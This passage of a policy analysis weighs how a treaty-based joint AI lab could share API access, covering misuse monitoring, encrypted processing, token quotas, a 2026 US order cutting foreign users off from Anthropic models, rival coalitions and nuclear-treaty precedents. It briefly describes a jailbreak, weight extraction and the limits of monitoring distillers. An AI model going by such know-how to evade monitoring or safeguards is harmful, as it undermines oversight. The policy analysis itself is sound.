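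The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. This would be a bad idea for a joint lab. A wrongly suspected member would receive worse answers without knowing it, and no member could be sure that it was using the model its inspectors had approved. Openly suspending the account would be more honest and easier to appeal.

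### Can the lab read members' requests?

Detecting misuse requires keeping records of users' requests to the model. A ministry's requests might reveal unrepaired weaknesses in its computers or its position in a trade negotiation, and a drug company's might reveal its next product. The staff who read these records could come from rival states.

Businesses raised much the same objection in 2026. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, they had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks across different sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. Banks and other regulated companies found the policy difficult to accept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude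 logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a group representing large financial companies helped define what they would need. They wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. Governments negotiating a joint lab would have to answer the same questions.

Anthropic's solution, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, leaves the records in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems search the records for misuse and send any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review it. This makes sense for a bank, which wants to catch a thief using its credentials or an employee breaking the rules, but a government that had ordered the misuse itself would ignore the warning.

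OpenAI has a variation that would suit a treaty better. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that checks for misuse across many requests without letting staff see their content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that the company would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. A joint lab that received such a signal would know something was wrong but might not know what. The treaty could let a small panel from uninvolved states open the relevant records with a key that the lab and the member had split beforehand. The member would have to agree in advance to be suspended if it withheld its half.

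Encrypted processing could give members stronger protection. The user's computer encrypts the request, and only a protected area of the lab's chip can decrypt it. The model runs inside that area, and even the people who operate the machine can't read the exchange. Before sending anything, the user's software obtains proof from the chip of what it is running, as it would when verifying the model. Some mathematical methods compute on data without decrypting it, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

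With encrypted processing, staff can't read users' requests to investigate misuse. Software inside the protected area can look for known kinds of misuse, but people often discover new kinds by reading suspicious requests and working out what the user was trying to do. They also clear users whom the software has flagged by mistake. Without this review, the lab would probably have to either tolerate more misuse or suspend more innocent users.

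Members could instead run the model on machines in their own territory, with the weights sealed so that they could use but not copy them. Shevlane discusses methods of encrypting a model so that it works properly only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can store. Requests to a local machine would never leave the country, and the machine might keep working if a foreign government restricted access. The White House imposed such a restriction in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

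However, Shevlane calls control over locally run systems "an uphill struggle", and it would be very difficult for a joint lab. A member's engineers could spend months attacking the hardware in private. If they extracted the weights even once, the lab could never get them back. The lab could issue keys that expire each week, but these, like the renewable chip certificates Belfield describes, would take away most of the member's independence. Permanent keys would preserve that independence, but the lab could then no longer suspend the member.

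| Arrangement | Who can read the requests | What the lab loses | What happens after expulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at the lab | The lab's staff | Nothing | Access ends at once |
| Records in the member's cloud | The member | Human review, unless the member agrees to it | Access ends at once |
| Encrypted processing at the lab | The user only, if the hardware is sound | Investigation of suspicious requests | Access ends at once |
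| Sealed weights on the member's soil | The member | Most monitoring, and physical custody of the model | Access ends when the key expires, unless the member has broken the seal |

Encrypted processing looks like the best compromise for ordinary government and business use, provided the lab reserves its most dangerous functions for users who accept full review. Anthropic already does something similar by letting customers who are exempt from data retention keep that exemption while using the Cyber Verification Program for internal work. Sealed weights would be reasonable mainly for models whose loss would do little harm, such as one no stronger than the open models already available.

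### Dividing a limited supply

API access can run short, unlike a published discovery, because each request uses chips that could have served another user. Once the lab's computers reach capacity, its members compete for access.

Suppose, for example, that the lab can process one trillion tokens a day for 40 members, and that the treaty divides half of this supply equally and half in proportion to each member's contribution to the budget. The equal half gives every member 500 ÷ 40 = 12.5 billion tokens. A member that pays 1 per cent of the budget also gets 1 per cent of the other 500 billion, or 5 billion, for a total of 17.5 billion a day.

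| Share of the budget | From the equal half | From the contribution half | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 billion | 0 | 12.5 billion |
| 1 per cent | 12.5 billion | 5 billion | 17.5 billion |
| 20 per cent | 12.5 billion | 100 billion | 112.5 billion |

Commercial prices give a rough idea of what these quotas are worth. Anthropic charges vetted users of Mythos 5.2 from $8 per million tokens they send and $40 per million they receive. If users send three quarters of the tokens, the average price is $16 per million, and 17.5 billion tokens a day are worth about $102 million a year. With a budget of $10 billion, also an invented figure, the 1 per cent member would pay $100 million and roughly break even. The 20 per cent member would pay $2 billion for access worth about $660 million, so it would need other reasons to pay, such as the safety it gains from everyone else's restraint.

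The equal half makes the scheme attractive to poor states, but it also makes existing members reluctant to admit more of them. A forty-first member that paid nothing would take about 12.2 billion tokens a day from the other 40. They would welcome it more if it brought chips or electricity. The lab could also buy more computers, or move some from research to answering requests, but then it would improve its models more slowly and their advantage over the outside option would shrink.

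Besides the formula, members would argue about access at busy times, since many of them would want to use the model during the same working hours, or urgently during an epidemic. They would also argue about access to larger models, whose tokens cost more to produce. Commercial developers already ration their best systems. On two of Anthropic's plans, for example, customers can spend no more than half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models before paying extra.

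Some members wouldn't use their full quota. The lab could reassign their unused tokens to approved users, perhaps paying the states that gave them up. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell access, and a joint lab would have the same reason to forbid members to sell their tokens, since a buyer might be someone the lab had never checked.

Shevlane suggests quotas as a check on copying, but a quota large enough to be useful to a whole country won't prevent distillation. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged peak of 3 million exchanges a day would use 6 billion tokens, about a third of the 1 per cent member's daily allowance. At 5,000 tokens each, the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used would take less than a quarter of one day's allowance. The lab would have to rely on monitoring instead, which becomes harder as members get more privacy for their requests.

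## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Claude

An API operator can stop serving a user at any moment, and its government can order it to. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to the company's two newest models. No foreign government had limited its own AI development in return for using them, so the episode isn't a direct test of the joint-lab bargain. It is still good evidence on two terms of the participation condition, *d* (the chance that access arrives as promised) and *o* (what a state can get elsewhere).

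### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to a few dozen organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only recipient outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, spent the spring asking for access. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without success, and that the White House opposed wider access on security grounds. Leading American banks could already use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their software, but European banks could not. A few days before the report, OpenAI had shared its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with EU authorities.

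Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher whom Schaefer interviewed, thought Anthropic might simply want the best testers and the lowest risk of a leak. The British institute had a record of testing frontier models, while the ability of the EU's AI Office was unknown. If he is right, competence was part of the obstacle. A joint lab would need to hold any agency that handled its most dangerous models to a similar standard, and members whose agencies fell short would complain that they had paid for something they couldn't use.

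In late May, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos through Project Glasswing for defensive work only, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports from Bloomberg's sources. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on conditions. The most sensitive, according to Info.sk, was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. ENISA therefore did not yet have a working account when the US government intervened.

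### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive covering Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, the version for vetted users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred every foreign national from using them, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, Americans included, "to ensure compliance", but kept its other models available.

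The statement doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't keep serving Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, and a company that has never checked its users' nationality can hardly check it in one evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they now need such checks.

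The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic had a stake in the matter, and officials may have had better reasons than the ones they shared.

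The order also came during a wider dispute between the US government and Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It isn't clear whether this dispute, in which foreign users had no part, influenced the June order. But a joint lab's members could lose access because the host government had fallen out with the lab's managers.

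### Who got access back, and when

American organisations got access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

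The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned, and Anthropic resumed its plan to expand Glasswing abroad. But according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit.

After the formal controls ended, foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained "in limbo", according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. The order was only one cause of the delay, because the two sides had also argued for months about the type and scope of access. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

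By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version. The Commission told Bloomberg that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1. An unnamed source said that Britain's institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original, hadn't received 5.1 either. A treaty's promise of access to a named model would likewise lose value with every release. A better clause would entitle members to the strongest version that the lab lets any outside user run.

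Allies were still looking for firmer assurances in November. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted priority access for Australia and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. She hoped the administration's position might shift now that her party had won a majority in Congress. Her proposal is one legislator's opinion, and it is based on old alliances rather than a promise to restrain AI. Anthropic's offer to ENISA came closer to an exchange, but the return under discussion was access to EU systems, not a limit on what Europe could build.

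### How much did the order damage reliability?

The damage was small if measured only by time. A customer that loses Fable 5 for 18 days in a year still gets about 95 per cent of the access it expected. The state in the earlier worked example, with *m* = 10, *o* = 4, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 5, would join as long as *d* was above 0.75, so an occasional outage of two or three weeks would not change its decision.

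But access is worth more on some days than on others. A government needs a cyber model most during an attack, which may also be when the host is most likely to restrict it. Suppose a state gets half the value of access in emergencies and expects the host to cut it off in six out of ten of them. Even if the service never fails at other times, the state can count on only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 of the value, so it stays out.

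The June order probably changed beliefs about emergencies more than it changed average availability. Foreign ministries, which could previously treat a cut-off as a remote possibility, learned that a single letter could end access without giving reasons and that close allies would not be exempt.

### What governments said and did

European politicians described the order as proof that Europe depended too much on the United States. Nolan (2026) collected their reactions four days later in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Many wanted Europe to develop its own models faster, and looked to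 the French company Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool its computing power with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This would be a kind of joint lab without the United States. Carraro and Siniscalco assume in their model that no such rival club can form, but the order made one more attractive.

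The European Commission proposed the main European building programme, the Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, before the order. Nolan reports that it would aim for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. The Commission hadn't confirmed how to finance it. One of the proposed laws aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the EU has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If that computing power also tripled, the EU's share would rise to about 14 per cent, assuming computing power elsewhere stayed the same.

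In the weeks after the cut-off, governments also kept asking for access. The day after the controls ended, a Commission spokesman said he looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic. An EU delegation was in the United States to prepare a dialogue that would probably cover frontier models and chip supply. The Commission wanted the models but would not change EU laws in exchange, and Axios quotes the spokesman as insisting that those laws were not up for negotiation. An AI treaty would require a different concession, new limits on developers, but would face some of the same resistance.

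Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process, so that they would apply similar standards instead of having rules imposed on them. A joint lab could meet this request better than a commercial contract, because the lab's members would vote on the access rules.

Governments kept seeking access from an unreliable supplier because they gave up little to get it. When *c* is close to zero, even a low *d* is good enough. They could reasonably be much more demanding if access required them to accept a ban on building frontier models at home.

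### Open-weight models as a fallback

A state that loses access to an American model can download an open one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A government willing to wait that long can run a model roughly as good as today's best on computers it controls, where no foreign government can switch it off. Its *o* is therefore very reliable and not far below *m*.

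Chinese developers supply most of these models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese models the global default for open-weight AI and attributes their success largely to price. Any company with servers can host them, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

The four-month figure probably understates how far the fallback lags in the most sensitive work. It describes general progress, and a model can match last winter's leader on average while remaining well behind it at finding flaws in software. Manhattan Institute also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. These weaknesses would matter to a ministry that wanted a model to defend its networks, but much less for translating documents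 or helping a hospital with its paperwork. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, told Nolan that if Europe was only a few percentage points behind, catching up might not be worth the cost.

The lag between closed and open models limits how long a joint lab's capped model can outperform open ones. If the lag stays at four months, anyone can download an equally good model about four months after developers outside the treaty pass the cap, and membership then offers no better performance. This would take longer if the United States and China both signed and stopped their companies from passing the cap, because open developers would fall under the same limits and would have fewer new closed models to distill. If China stayed out, the lab would have to compete with free Chinese models indefinitely.

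American policy could also shorten the lag. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting American labs cooperate on security without fear of antitrust law, provided they regularly publish the weights of capable models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This would help users everywhere, and would make access to a members-only API a weaker incentive to join a treaty.

### Two clubs that ask for less

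Governments that want AI from one of the great powers can also join an organisation that doesn't require them to limit AI development. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that it launched in December 2025. China led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026.

| Question | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, as of mid-2026 | 29 founding members in July 2026, with seven more signatories by the end of that month |
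| What does it offer? | An effort to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and cooperation on supply chains | International cooperation, shared benefits, and wider access to AI technologies and services |
| What does it ask? | Cooperation on investment security, sensitive technology and unfair trade practices | Joint contributions, which the official announcement does not specify |
| Does it limit members' AI development? | No | The official announcement mentions no limit |

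The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reproduces the full Pax Silica Declaration. The declaration says signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology, and it lists frontier models among the areas for partnership. This wording does not create a right to access. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel already belonged to Pax Silica when the order was issued on 12 June, and their citizens lost access to Fable 5 along with other foreign users.

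The cut-off didn't deter new members from joining the Pax Silica coalition. The European Commission signed the coalition's declaration for the EU on 25 June, while the order was still in force. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) lists a stronger chip supply and opportunities for European business as expected benefits, and doesn't mention access to models. At a summit the same day, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The State Department, asked about the Anthropic order, said that promoting American technology was compatible with protecting it.

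Pax Silica's practical benefits mostly concern goods. One planned project would speed trusted partners' shipments of AI equipment through Panama. In November ten participants, including the United States, Britain, Japan and India, signed a further declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. It calls protecting sensitive technologies a shared task and sets up working groups on matters such as AI adoption, supply chains and security. Its preamble mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the declaration does not promise any member access to a model. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes software and knowledge whose theft would give an adversary a military advantage, which could easily cover model weights. If anything, members have agreed to help guard frontier models more clearly than the United States has agreed to share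 them.

Joining Pax Silica can still have drawbacks. The Philippines, which expects to sign before the end of 2026, has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre for advanced electronics. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) describes a controversy over environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities there. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States.

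WAICO has a more formal structure, since its members signed an agreement creating an independent intergovernmental organisation. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops safely and fairly for the benefit of all humanity. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, gives a fuller list of objectives in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), including wider access to AI technologies and services. The ministry's announcement doesn't promise members a particular model, a supply of chips or a quota of computing time.

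WAICO's founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Fudan University (2026) reports that Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and four other countries signed on 31 July. WAICO has therefore attracted many of the states that Dennis and colleagues expect to care most about shared benefits. But Chinese companies already publish their best-known models for anyone to download, so a government doesn't need to join to use them. Any benefit exclusive to members will have to be training, infrastructure or subsidised computing.

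Kazakhstan belongs to both organisations, according to The National's list of Pax Silica members, and can take whatever each provides. This is an awkward precedent for a joint lab, because a state that can get benefits from two great powers without giving up any AI development will want considerably more from a treaty that forbids it to develop AI.

### Are shared benefits redundant, or a trap?

The events of 2026 help assess two objections that GovAI's researchers raise: that markets may make benefit sharing redundant, and that access may leave the recipient dependent on the supplier.

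The redundancy objection is strong for ordinary models, because Anthropic's older models worked throughout June and foreigners could also use rival products. It is much weaker for the most dangerous capabilities, which companies were not selling on the open market. The Commission needed five months and many meetings to get one agency access to Mythos. A treaty that gave members a clear right to use such a model would have been quite valuable to the Commission.

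Competition helped the EU, since OpenAI supplied a cyber model when Anthropic would not. But both companies are subject to the US government. Axios reports that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of official concerns. Buying from both protects a country if one company stops supplying it, but not if the US government restricts both. Only buying from suppliers in different jurisdictions protects against that, and at the frontier the other supplier would have to be China or a new consortium of middle powers.

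Many countries already depend on American AI without any treaty, so a joint lab might replace that dependence with a milder one, because members would have votes, written rules and a right of appeal. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments had concluded they would use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Members of a joint lab could do the same for many purposes by keeping open models as a backup.

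After the June order, European politicians could at least propose spending more on Mistral, but TAISC would make it illegal for a European company to train a model above 10²³ FLOP. The company's researchers would also have moved to other work years before it tried. Dependence is therefore a stronger objection to a joint lab than to the commercial arrangements that failed in June.

The best reply is to make members' commitments depend on continued access. If the lab cut a member off for more than, say, 60 days without a vote, the compute threshold would no longer bind that member. This would protect honest members and give the host a reason to restore service, since other states would otherwise start training their own models. It would also make the treaty more fragile. A member that secretly wanted to leave could provoke a suspension, and a dispute over access could turn into an AI race.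 The released member would also recover slowly, because it would need chips and experienced staff before it could train its own models.

### Could members have kept the model on?

A treaty giving several states joint control of Claude's off switch would probably not, on its own, have stopped the order of 12 June. The government relied that evening on its legal authority over an American company, without seizing any computers, and it could have done the same if the machines had been abroad. Anthropic is considering Australia as a second location for training data centres, according to Head Topics, but moving the machines there wouldn't free the company from American law.

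A treaty can remove that kind of authority. Host countries often grant international organisations immunity from local courts and officials, and a joint lab with this immunity could lawfully have refused to comply with the Commerce Department's letter. The immunity would have to cover staff as well as users, because the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, and a similar order would stop most of a multinational lab's researchers from working. To enforce the order, the US government would have had to break a treaty and send people into the building, which seems unlikely over a jailbreak as narrow as the one Anthropic describes.

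A host that cared enough could still cut off other members. Divided keys, which require several members to act together to operate a switch, stop the host from using the lab's own software to exclude others. But an API also needs power, network connections, working machines and staff, and losing any one of them would end the service. Part-ownership doesn't guarantee access either, as Iran found with its share in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France.

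An emergency stop can't wait for a vote when a model starts attacking outside computers. One solution is to let a few safety officers halt the model immediately, provided the halt applies to every user, including the host's own ministries. Any halt that singled out particular states would need a vote. The host would then lose access itself whenever it cut off others without a vote. In June, switching the models off for everyone hurt American customers too, and within two weeks the government had let more than 100 American institutions back in. An equal-treatment rule would have required it to let everyone back in at the same time.

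This rule matters more if the lab checks users' identities. Anthropic shut out Americans along with foreigners, perhaps because it had no quick way to tell them apart. A joint lab that verified its API users to keep out criminals would know which state had nominated each one, so it could also exclude one country for political reasons in seconds, without affecting anyone else.

Members could also put complete copies of the model in several countries. Suppose that in a given year each host has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off foreign users, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of having the weights stolen. With sites in three countries that act independently, the chance that all three cut off foreign users falls to 0.1 per cent, while the chance of at least one theft rises to about 3 per cent. Three close allies might well act together, which would make the chance of all three cutting off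 access higher than 0.1 per cent. If one site closed to foreign users, members would also have to compete for the remaining computers.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what a stolen model could do. If the model is no stronger than the open models already available, theft would do little harm, and members should insist on several sites. If it could help its user attack a power grid, a single well-guarded site may be safer, but every other member would then have to trust the host country.

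## Nuclear assistance as a reason to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have traded technology for restraint before, and proposals for an AI treaty often cite the example. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency to use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, though it never became the large uranium store he had described. Its inspectors apply safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting civilian nuclear material or equipment to weapons. Its technical cooperation programme provides training, equipment and advice. Brown (2012), in *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"*, describes the agency's purpose as reducing the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons.

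The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned the idea into an exchange:

- Article II: states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- Article III: these states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities.
- Article IV: all parties have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

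The treaty let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and those states promised to negotiate disarmament. Almost every country has since joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Article IV doesn't specify how much nuclear technology a party will get or who will supply it.

### Did the promise of technology bring states in?

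*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from five case studies that security agreements use benefit sharing to encourage participation. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry, so the paper suggests that an AI agreement could include sharing safe applications of AI. The case studies show that governments offer such benefits, but not that any state signed because of them, and states had several other reasons to sign the NPT.

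Many states had no interest in nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists only 17 countries that pursued them between 1954 and 2009. Another 28 had power reactors, or had started building them, but never pursued weapons. For most countries, signing meant giving up something they had never planned to build, so their cost *c* in the participation condition, *d*(*m* − *o*) + *s* > *c*, was close to zero and almost any reward would have been enough.

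Some countries that could have built nuclear weapons had an ally to protect them instead. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report that Bleek and Lorber found evidence that security guarantees reduce the incentive to develop nuclear weapons. Such a guarantee also lowers *c*, because a protected state loses less by renouncing nuclear weapons. In Japan's case, Miller finds it hard to separate the effect of the American guarantee from the effects of public opposition to nuclear weapons and of the NPT itself. He adds that Japan's nuclear industry had a strong interest in keeping its foreign trade.

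Membership can also reassure other governments. Kaplow (2015) finds that states whose treaty memberships show stronger support for non-proliferation are less likely to face economic sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. This would be part of *s*, the safety a state gains from its own signature. But states that join more treaties may have less to hide. Membership also doesn't reliably protect a state, since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 while Iran was a party to the NPT.

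In a few cases assistance clearly mattered. Sweden started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for making weapons. Miller describes how Sweden came to rely on American heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and then chose a reactor design that needed American fuel. By the 1960s it couldn't build a bomb without crippling its energy plans. This dependence was a significant reason Sweden gave up the idea, though not the only one.

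Taiwan is an even clearer case of the influence of nuclear supply, though there it helped to enforce a promise already made. Taiwan had ratified the NPT in 1970. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials present argued that Taiwan had to accept American demands about its nuclear programme, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. American threats to withdraw military protection and aid also helped to enforce the promise.

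Ukraine is the closest example of a state joining the treaty in return for inducements. It had inherited Soviet warheads, and it joined in 1994 after Russia and the United States promised it reactor fuel, money and respect for its borders. Russia broke the promise about borders in 2014. Because Ukraine was offered so many inducements together, we can't tell from its decision how much peaceful technology was worth on its own. But the case does illustrate what can happen to a state that gives up a capability and later finds that *d* was lower than it thought.

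Nuclear assistance seems to have been a secondary reason for joining the NPT. It probably did more to keep a few technically advanced states from building weapons than to persuade the other members to join.

### Assistance for non-members

For decades, nuclear assistance was not a club good, because suppliers did not reserve it for members of the NPT. The IAEA, which inspects NPT members, is 11 years older than the treaty, and a state can belong to one without the other. India, Israel and Pakistan have not signed the NPT, but they are IAEA members and have received technical cooperation. India has also held one of the seats on the agency's 35-member governing board that go to states with advanced nuclear technology.

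Direct assistance between governments was no more exclusive. Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008) found that suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies. States were less likely to receive help if they had legally renounced nuclear weapons and more likely if they were pursuing them. His *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) also found very little support for the claim that non-proliferation norms guided suppliers. Between 1950 and 2000, Argentina signed 92 agreements entitling it to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge, and Brazil signed 70, compared with an average of about 15 per country. Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995, and Brazil until 1998. For states like these, *o* was about as large as *m*.

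Suppliers slowly closed this gap. In 1978 the United States began requiring customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it hadn't supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty within six years, which fits the theory that excluding countries from nuclear trade leads them to join, but both had also returned to civilian rule and agreed to inspect each other's facilities.

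The value of the assistance has also been modest for many members. Ford (2018), then a US assistant secretary of state, said in his speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* that the United States was the programme's largest contributor and had given more than $374 million in voluntary contributions since 2010. Divided among more than a hundred recipient countries, this is less than half a million dollars each per year. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* reports that some governments in the Global South have distanced themselves from the agency because they can't see how it would help them. A joint lab that offered poor members a small API quota and little help in using it could expect a similar response.

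### The exemption for India

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States. The supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response, and the 1992 rule then shut India out of most nuclear trade. By the mid-2000s, a shortage of uranium was limiting the output of its nuclear power stations.

In July 2005, President Bush and Prime Minister Singh agreed to reopen trade in nuclear fuel and reactor parts. Fuhrmann quotes Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, calling India "a natural partner", and explains the deal mainly as an attempt to balance China's rising power. The 45 governments in the suppliers' group approved an exemption in September 2008. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, and continue its voluntary halt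 to testing. It kept its weapons and could make more plutonium in the other reactors.

India thus obtained most of what Article IV offers without accepting Article II. Supporters could reply that inspectors gained access to more Indian reactors than before, and that decades of exclusion had not persuaded India to disarm. No party left the NPT in protest. However, China then supplied two more reactors to Pakistan, claiming they were covered by an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group.

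The threat to keep excluding India was credible while India was poor and isolated, but not once the United States wanted it as an ally. The threat to exclude the United States was similarly hard to believe in the simulation by Buchner and colleagues. Members of a joint lab should expect the same pressure to make exceptions if a large non-member offers them a market or a military partnership. Requiring a unanimous vote for exemptions would give only limited protection, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus and the United States still persuaded all the other members to agree to India's exemption.

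### Does peaceful assistance help to spread the bomb?

Assistance can also undermine a treaty by giving recipients the ability the treaty is meant to contain. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear cooperation has done this. He studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000 and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. He counts help that most people would consider harmless as assistance, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

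The dissertation that preceded the article explains the method. Fuhrmann followed each country year by year until it started a weapons programme, and estimated its risk of starting one with a Cox model:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx* + controls)

Here *h*(*t*) is the risk in year *t* for a country that hasn't started, *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline risk that can vary over time, and *x* is the number of cooperation agreements the country has signed so far. A positive *β* means each further agreement raises the risk. The controls include wealth, industrial capacity, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers and NPT membership. Fuhrmann found that *β* was positive and statistically significant, and it remained so when he varied the model. One version also controlled for sensitive assistance, meaning help with bomb design, weapons-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting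 plutonium from used fuel.

He counted agreements cumulatively because a supplier can't take knowledge back. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, it destroyed the building but not what Iraqi scientists had learned. He also cites North Korea. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and completed a research reactor in the country in 1965. North Korea later built its own reactor, left the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006.

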